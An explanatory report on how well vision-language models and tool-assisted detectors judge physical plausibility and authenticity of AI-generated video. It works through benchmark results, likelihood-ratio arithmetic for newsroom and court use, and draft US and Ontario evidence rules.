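All six generators score around 0.8 on VBench, a widely used benchmark of visual quality, but their physics scores differ almost threefold. A clip's visual quality is therefore a poor guide to whether its motion is right. The two scales measure different things, so 0.8 and 0.42 are not directly comparable.

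The mean of 0.42 includes zeros for videos in which the objects did not move in even roughly the right direction, so it does not describe a typical error. If one block took 3.8 times as long as the other, S would be 0.42. For projectiles and pushed blocks, the score is the share of scenes in which the correct object went farther. Guessing would get about half right, so the scores near zero for pushed blocks probably reflect videos in which the basic motion failed.

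The main obstacle for someone checking a clip is finding anything to measure. Even the sliding-block test needs matching materials, slopes and releases. Thozhiyoor and colleagues used mechanical guides to release most objects, recorded more than 750 videos and kept 401 scenes, rejecting takes in which, for example, a ball was spinning or a pendulum swung too far. Footage of a street or a flood rarely contains two events that match this closely, and a viewer could not confirm the conditions anyway. If one slope was slightly wetter than the other, a genuine clip would appear to violate physics.

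Camera movement can also lower the score. When Thozhiyoor and colleagues added a 10% sideways pan to their real projectile videos, the score fell from 1.000 to 0.417, though the pan hardly affected scores for most of the other phenomena.

There is no cut-off for a single clip either. Real recordings average 0.88 to 1.00, depending on the phenomenon, but an average does not show how low a single real one can score. The frame rate also limits the measurement. At 16 frames per second, arrivals after 12 and 13 frames give an S of 0.96, even though the blocks may have landed at almost the same moment.

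### Giving the model tools

A more flexible approach is to keep the vision-language model as the judge and use specialised software to supply the visual information it perceives poorly. Chow, Mao and colleagues tried this in *PhysBench* (January 2025) with a system called PhysAgent. It first sorts a question by topic and adds relevant facts, such as that a shadow moves the opposite way from the light. It then runs programs that estimate depth, outline objects and identify them, and has the model reason step by step and check its answer.

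PhysBench has 10,002 questions with four options each, about the properties of objects, their positions and movements, the scene (including light and camera angle), and events such as collisions. GPT-4o's scores, in per cent, were:

| | Unaided | Step by step | PhysAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | 56.9 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Relationships | 64.8 | 70.5 | 84.2 |
| Scene | 30.1 | 36.0 | 45.0 |
| Events | 46.9 | 47.7 | 51.3 |

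Chow and colleagues report an overall improvement of 18.4%, which appears to be relative to the original score and would make it about nine points. Because PhysAgent includes step-by-step reasoning, the middle column is the fairer comparison for its tools and added facts. They helped most with positions and distances, which depth software measures. They added less than four points on events, which matter most for judging whether motion is possible. The small open model Phi-3V gained only 0.2 points on events over its unaided score.

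*REVEAL* (Tsai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses tools to help models judge whether footage is real. The system, originally called LAVID, can show a model nine processed versions of a clip, including a depth map, the outlines of objects and a picture of how each part of the frame moves. It uses labelled sample clips to pick the tools that suit each model and to rewrite the prompt. If the model finds signs of AI generation with any of the chosen tools, the system labels the clip fake.

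The published scores are accuracy and F1. If the test on clips from the generator Kling had equal numbers of real and generated clips, they imply these rates, in per cent:

| | Fakes caught, asked directly | Fakes caught, with tools | Real clips flagged, asked directly | Real clips flagged, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 15 | 45 | 7 | 25 |
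| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 76 | 13 | 22 |

(For the direct question, the table uses whichever of three wordings gave the model its best average accuracy across all generators.)

Gemini's result is the most encouraging, because it caught more than twice as many fakes without flagging more real clips. Qwen made a similar gain, but its false alarms more than tripled. Such an increase is likely when one suspicious result is enough to flag a clip, because each tool adds another chance of a mistake. The small LLaVA model could hardly use the tools.

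The system probably does not detect impossible events. It gives the model eight consecutive frames, which cover about a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second. Tsai and colleagues got similar results whether they used the first, middle or last eight frames. Their examples of useful evidence include depth maps that are too smooth.

These are 2024 models. *TUE-Detector* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen tools to newer ones, then had GPT-5.4 revise the toolset based on how well each tool had worked. Without any additional training, GPT-5.4 was 69.1% accurate on the benchmark ViF-Bench with the first toolset and 75.1% with the revised one. The share of fakes it caught fell from 59% to 51%, but its overall accuracy rose because it accepted more real clips, about 99% instead of 79% if the two classes count equally. The revised toolset could therefore still suit a newsroom worried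 about rejecting genuine footage.

Wu and colleagues do not give GPT-5.4's score without tools, so the gain from the tools is unknown. Scores from other papers cannot replace the missing score because results for the same model can differ widely between papers. VideoVeritas was 90.6% accurate on ViF-Bench in Wu and colleagues' tests but 57.9% in those of Zhang and colleagues. Wu and colleagues also report 57.0% accuracy for tool use in the style of LAVID. If the test had equal numbers of real and fake videos, the reported F1 of 71.4% is too high to be consistent with that accuracy and the reported share of fakes caught, so the comparison is unreliable.

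Training a model to use the tools made far more difference. Their detector, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 96.9% accuracy. This fell to 71.3% when they hid the tools' results from it at the time of judging, so it does depend on them. But the readings in their examples are mostly statistics of brightness, sharpness and colour. In one example, the detector correctly rejects a clip in which a flashlight bends, but the readings shown do not measure the flashlight's shape.

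In *PhysMRV*, the prompt also includes captions, a written outline of the physical events and similar examples from TRAVL's training clips. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, writes the captions and the outline from one frame per second. If the violation falls between those frames, both will leave it out.

### More frames

Tests so far show little benefit from sampling more frames to avoid missing events. Chow and colleagues gave three open models between 1 and 32 frames per video. The models did about as well with one frame as with many, and going beyond eight brought no further improvement. One of them, Mantis, often stopped following instructions or refused to answer when given more frames. On IntPhys 2, most models got worse with more frames, and in GenVideoLens the effect varied by model and question.

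These averages do not show whether more frames help with brief events. For many of the questions, one frame may be as informative as 32, and a model that cannot compare frames will not gain from more of them. A better test would use only events that the usual sample misses and check whether the same model catches them at a higher frame rate.

Some judgements are impossible without the extra frames. At two frames per second, blocks that land after 1.00 and 1.22 seconds could first appear at the bottom in the same frame. At 24 frames per second, the landings are about five frames apart. Tracking software can use every frame to time them, whereas a vision-language model would have to process 240 frames for a ten-second clip and still detect the difference.

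## How much a model's verdict on authenticity is worth

The test results suggest a simple argument against letting a vision-language model vouch for footage:

1. To vouch for a clip, a judge must be able to tell when a clip is fake.
2. Fake clips give themselves away by breaking the laws of physics.
3. Vision-language models often fail to notice when a clip breaks those laws.
4. Vision-language models are therefore unfit to vouch for footage.

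The conclusion is right for current models, but physics is not the main reason.

### Where the argument goes wrong

There is good evidence that models miss physics violations, though newer models seem to judge plausibility better. The claim that fakes can be recognized by such violations is weaker, though it was true of many clips generated in 2025. For TRAVL's training set, Motamed and colleagues had generators such as Runway, Kling and Sora continue filmed physics experiments, without asking for anything impossible. They kept 894 clips with violations and discarded only about 70 that were plausible or static.

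Those scenes gave the generators many chances to make physical errors. *Physion-Eval* also favoured such scenes, yet experts found no physical error in about 17% of its third-person clips.

Models can also recognise fakes by other clues, so their failures on physics tests don't prove that they cannot detect fakes.

The conclusion survives because even perfect physical judgement would not be enough. Suppose a judge never made a mistake about whether the events in a clip look possible:

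| Clip | Verdict on the physics | What the checker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A generated ball falls at the right rate | Possible | No camera recorded it |
| Actors stage a street accident | Possible | A camera recorded it, but the accident was an act |
| A fire in Glasgow, captioned as Tel Aviv | Possible | The footage is genuine and the caption is false |
| A car flies in a scene with visual effects | Impossible | An editor altered the footage, perhaps without AI |
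| A helicopter hovers with motionless blades | Apparently impossible | A camera recorded it |

A helicopter's rotor can seem to stand still on video because of the camera's frame rate. If a rotor with four blades turns 7.5 times a second and the camera records 30 frames a second, the rotor makes a quarter turn between frames. Each blade is then exactly where the next one was, so the rotor looks the same in every frame. Wide-angle lenses also make shadow tests less reliable, because they bend the straight lines that the tests depend on.

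Benchmarks tend to leave out edited real footage. Zou and colleagues' GenVideoLens, for example, excludes real clips with post-production effects, heavy occlusion or frequent scene cuts. A model's accuracy on the remaining real clips therefore does not show how often it would call an edited but real news report fake.

A real picture can still have a false caption. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, distinguishes authentication, which establishes that a picture is real, from verification, which establishes that what it is said to show is true. Its example is a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. Even if the photograph is real, the missile may not be Iranian. Reporters at The New York Times consulted experts to find out where the fragment came from.

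### From a verdict to a probability

A verdict's value as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the verdict is for a fake clip than for a real one. A ratio of 1 means that the verdict carries no information. The calculation uses odds, the probability that a clip is fake divided by the probability that it is real:

odds after the verdict = odds before × likelihood ratio.

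Motamed and colleagues tested LLaVA-NeXT on the same clips before and after TRAVL training. The share of implausible clips it flagged rose from 10.0% to 84.0%, and the share of real clips it flagged rose from 1.3% to 42.7%.

Suppose a newsroom receives 10,000 clips, of which one in ten is a fake with a visible violation and the rest are real. The odds that a clip is fake are 1 to 9 before anyone checks it.

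| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged, of 1,000 | 100 | 840 |
| Real clips flagged, of 9,000 | 117 | 3,843 |
| Likelihood ratio of "implausible" | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Chance that a flagged clip is fake | 46% | 18% |
| Likelihood ratio of "plausible" | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Chance that an accepted clip is fake | 9.2% | 3.0% |

After training, for example, the ratio for "implausible" is 84.0 divided by 42.7, or about 2. That turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 9, which is a probability of 18%.

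Training makes the model's "plausible" verdicts more reliable and its "implausible" verdicts apparently less so. Before training, the model calls nearly every clip plausible, so that verdict provides almost no information. It rarely calls a clip implausible, but it is right nearly half the time when it does. After training, more than four in five of its "implausible" verdicts are wrong.

The 46% is very uncertain because it depends on two false alarms among 150 real clips. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 4.7%, which would put the chance that a flagged clip is fake between 85% and 19%. The trained model's figure is much less uncertain, at roughly 15 to 21%.

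The calculation also makes these assumptions:

- The share of fakes is 10%. This figure is invented for the example.
- The model does as well on the newsroom's clips as on ImplausiBench.
- Every fake contains a clear violation, and there are no staged or edited clips.
- The newsroom knows nothing else about the clip.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption, the share of clips that are fake. A clip flagged by the trained model would have a 2% chance of being fake if 1% of all the clips were fake, and a 66% chance if half were.

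### If half the fakes obey physics

The assumption that every fake contains a violation is the least realistic. Suppose instead that half the fakes contain none, and that the model treats those as it treats real clips. The table adds a perfect judge of physics, one that flags every violation and no real clip:

| | Chance that an accepted clip is fake | Chance that a flagged clip is fake |
|---|---|---|
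| LLaVA-NeXT before training | 9.6% | 33% |
| LLaVA-NeXT after training | 6.6% | 14% |
| Perfect judge of physics | 5.3% | 100% |

A judge with perfect physical judgement would be reliable when it called a clip fake, but its "plausible" verdict would be hardly better evidence that a clip is real than the trained model's. It would accept every real clip and half of the fakes, giving that verdict a likelihood ratio (fake to real) of 0.5. For any judge that relies only on physics and treats lawful fakes like real clips, this ratio cannot fall below the share of fakes that obey physics. As generators improve, that share approaches 1 and a "plausible" verdict stops being evidence that a clip is real.

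This may already have happened with Sora 2. PhyDetEx, the other model trained to judge plausibility, flagged that generator's clips about as often as real ones. If the reported rates are accurate, a flag would raise a 10% chance that a clip is fake to only about 11%.

### The case for using models

Models can also be trained to judge authenticity directly, without being asked about physics. VideoVeritas, which was trained this way, caught 79% of clips from the generator Wan 2.5 and wrongly flagged 6 to 7% of real clips of general scenes. If one clip in ten were a Wan fake, a flagged clip would have a 56 to 60% chance of being fake, and an accepted clip about a 2.4% chance. Both results are better than those of LLaVA-NeXT with TRAVL. But if the fakes came from Sora 2, an accepted clip would still have a 6.5% chance of being fake.

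General models are also improving quickly. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 88% on Verus-Bench, far ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If its error rate is the same on real and generated clips, and 10% of the clips it checks are generated, a clip it judges real would have a 1.5% chance of being generated, and a clip it flags would have a 45% chance. More than half of its flags would be wrong, despite its high accuracy, because real clips would outnumber generated ones nine to one.

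These ratios also depend on the prompt as much as on the model. Based on the accuracies Zou and colleagues report, a "fake" verdict from Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a likelihood ratio of 5.4 with the direct question, but only 1 with the longer prompt, which made the model flag every clip as fake.

Another defence is that a model only needs to flag clips for a person to review, but this depends on how well the person judges them. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, they did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They were also below chance on video, mainly because they too readily dismissed genuine clips as AI-generated. Legal training did not help, and participants' confidence was a poor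 guide to their accuracy.

The study spread 28 items over four kinds of media, so its result for video can depend heavily on which clips the researchers chose. In other studies, people scored well above chance on clips with clear physical errors. Still, a reviewer who only rewatches a flagged clip may add little, and one who tends to dismiss genuine video is unlikely to overrule the model when it wrongly flags a real clip.

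Reviewers can check a fault that the model reports at a stated time and place, but a verdict of "real" gives them nothing specific to check because it means only that the model found no fault. They can do better by looking for evidence outside the clip, such as who filmed it, where, and whether other cameras recorded the same event.

### Sorting, accusing and certifying

The same verdict can be good enough for one use and dangerous for another, depending on what a mistake costs.

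When the model is used for sorting, its verdicts determine which clips people examine first. If every fake contained a violation, the trained LLaVA-NeXT would flag 4,683 of the 10,000 clips for review, including 840 of the 1,000 fakes. The same number of clips picked at random would contain about 468 fakes. A false alarm takes some of the reviewers' time. A missed fake does no extra harm as long as everyone treats unflagged clips as unchecked. If editors start treating unflagged clips as cleared, the newsroom is using the model to certify footage.

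An accusation needs much stronger evidence. If a newsroom wants to be 95% sure before it publicly calls a clip fake, the odds that the clip is fake have to rise from 1:9 to 19:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 171. A model that catches 84% of fakes would reach this only if it flagged no more than 0.5% of real clips. To show that its false-alarm rate is that low, testers would need to run it on about 600 real clips without a false alarm. ImplausiBench has only 150 real clips, and GenVideoLens has 100.

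Several weaker pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Eight independent findings with a ratio of 2 each would reach 171, but asking the same model eight times would not, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

Wrongly judging real footage to be fake can do serious harm. Poynter (2026), a journalism institute, describes how The Minnesota Star Tribune went through bystanders' videos of two killings frame by frame and contradicted Trump administration members' claims about the killings. A false verdict of "AI-generated" would have given officials a reason to dismiss that evidence.

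People who want to discredit a genuine video can also try several models until one calls it fake. If three models each flag 13% of real clips and their errors are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one will flag a given real clip. Schellmann and colleagues point out that calling a true report fake takes almost no effort and can work even though the claim is false, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. A screenshot of a model's verdict makes such a claim look better supported.

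A physics check is least suited to certifying a clip as real. To lower the chance that a clip is fake from 10% to 1%, a "real" verdict needs a likelihood ratio of 1/11, or about 0.09. If half the fakes obey physics, even a perfect judge of physics has a ratio of 0.5, which is far too high. A certifier would need other evidence of how the file was created, such as an intact signed record from the camera.

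### What courts require

US federal courts require little proof that an exhibit is authentic. Under Rule 901(a), the party offering it needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the exhibit is what the party claims. Testimony from a witness with knowledge of the exhibit can be enough.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, decided in May not to change Rule 901 for now because courts had seen few deepfakes. It cited a survey in which 15 judges reported dealing with deepfake issues. The survey covered 931 judges, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026), so the share was 1.6%. The survey doesn't measure the share of exhibits that are fake, since nobody counts the fakes that pass unnoticed. But if fakes are rare in court, a model that often raises false alarms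 would mostly flag genuine exhibits.

The committee has nevertheless drafted a Rule 901(c) to keep in reserve. It has two steps:

1. The party challenging an exhibit must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it with generative AI. A bare claim of "deepfake" does not count.
2. The party offering the exhibit must then show that it is more likely than not authentic.

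A witness who believes the video is genuine would not ordinarily be enough for the second step, since they could have been fooled too.

A flag from the trained LLaVA-NeXT should not satisfy the first step by itself, because the model flags 43% of real clips. The second step is less clear-cut. If the challenger's evidence leaves the judge at even odds and the model does not flag the video, the chance that it is authentic rises from 50% to 78%, assuming every fake shows a violation, or to 61%, assuming half do. Both figures meet a standard of "more likely than not". Even a weak tool could therefore decide a balanced case, provided the judge trusted error rates measured on a benchmark of cooking, sports and traffic scenes.

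A second draft rule, Rule 707, covers AI output that a party offers at trial without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. A model's opinion that a video is genuine would probably qualify. The party would have to show that the system works from sufficient data and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. This would ordinarily require an expert, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate.

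The committee's explanatory note lists questions a court should consider, and a chatbot's verdict on a clip would do badly on several of them:

- Has anyone validated the system in circumstances similar to the case? Benchmarks mostly contain short, clean clips, not footage from security or body cameras.
- Can others reproduce or audit the output? A company can change a chatbot without notice.
- Have independent evaluators tested it? Researchers have tested many models, but the results vary widely between generators and prompts.
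- Can anyone explain how it reached the result? A written explanation often names the wrong fault.

A judge deciding whether to admit an exhibit is not ordinarily bound by the evidence rules, so the judge might consider a model's verdict even if draft Rule 707 would keep it from the jury.

Neither draft is in force, and they may never be. The committee planned to consult technical experts in the autumn, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The proposal in the study of 1,783 adults goes further than the committee does. Once an opponent gives a specific reason to suspect AI, courts would routinely consider technical screening, the file's origin, its chain of custody and expert help, and no single tool would decide whether the evidence is authentic.

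Ontario is preparing rules on AI-generated evidence in civil cases. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a court could require a party that relies on acknowledged AI output to identify the system, its training data and the prompts, and to support its reliability. Material that a court finds to be undisclosed AI content would be presumed inadmissible, a rule that depends on someone being able to detect such content.

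Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee behind the Ontario rules, is particularly concerned about how prompts are worded. He gives the example of asking an AI system to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, versus asking it to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. Prompts can also change verdicts on video. Telling one InternVL model that the clips were AI-generated more than doubled the share of real clips it rejected. The proposed rule would not force a party to reveal its prompts, but a judge could exclude the output if the party withheld them.

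### What newsrooms require

Newsrooms have no equivalent of Rule 901. Schellmann and colleagues describe practices that vary with a newsroom's money, staff and time, from two-source rules to specialist teams that analyse video. They also found that reporters would prefer a plain answer from detection tools to a score, such as 70% confidence that an image is not AI-generated, which they often cannot explain to readers.

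If the 70% score for "real" were a true probability, the image would have a 30% chance of being generated. In a newsroom where one image in ten is fake, that would make it three times as likely to be fake as the average image there, even though the score appears to support its authenticity. Usually the score is not a true probability, because the tool has no information about how common fakes are among the newsroom's images. A plain "real" would be easier to publish, but it would hide the uncertainty without reducing it.
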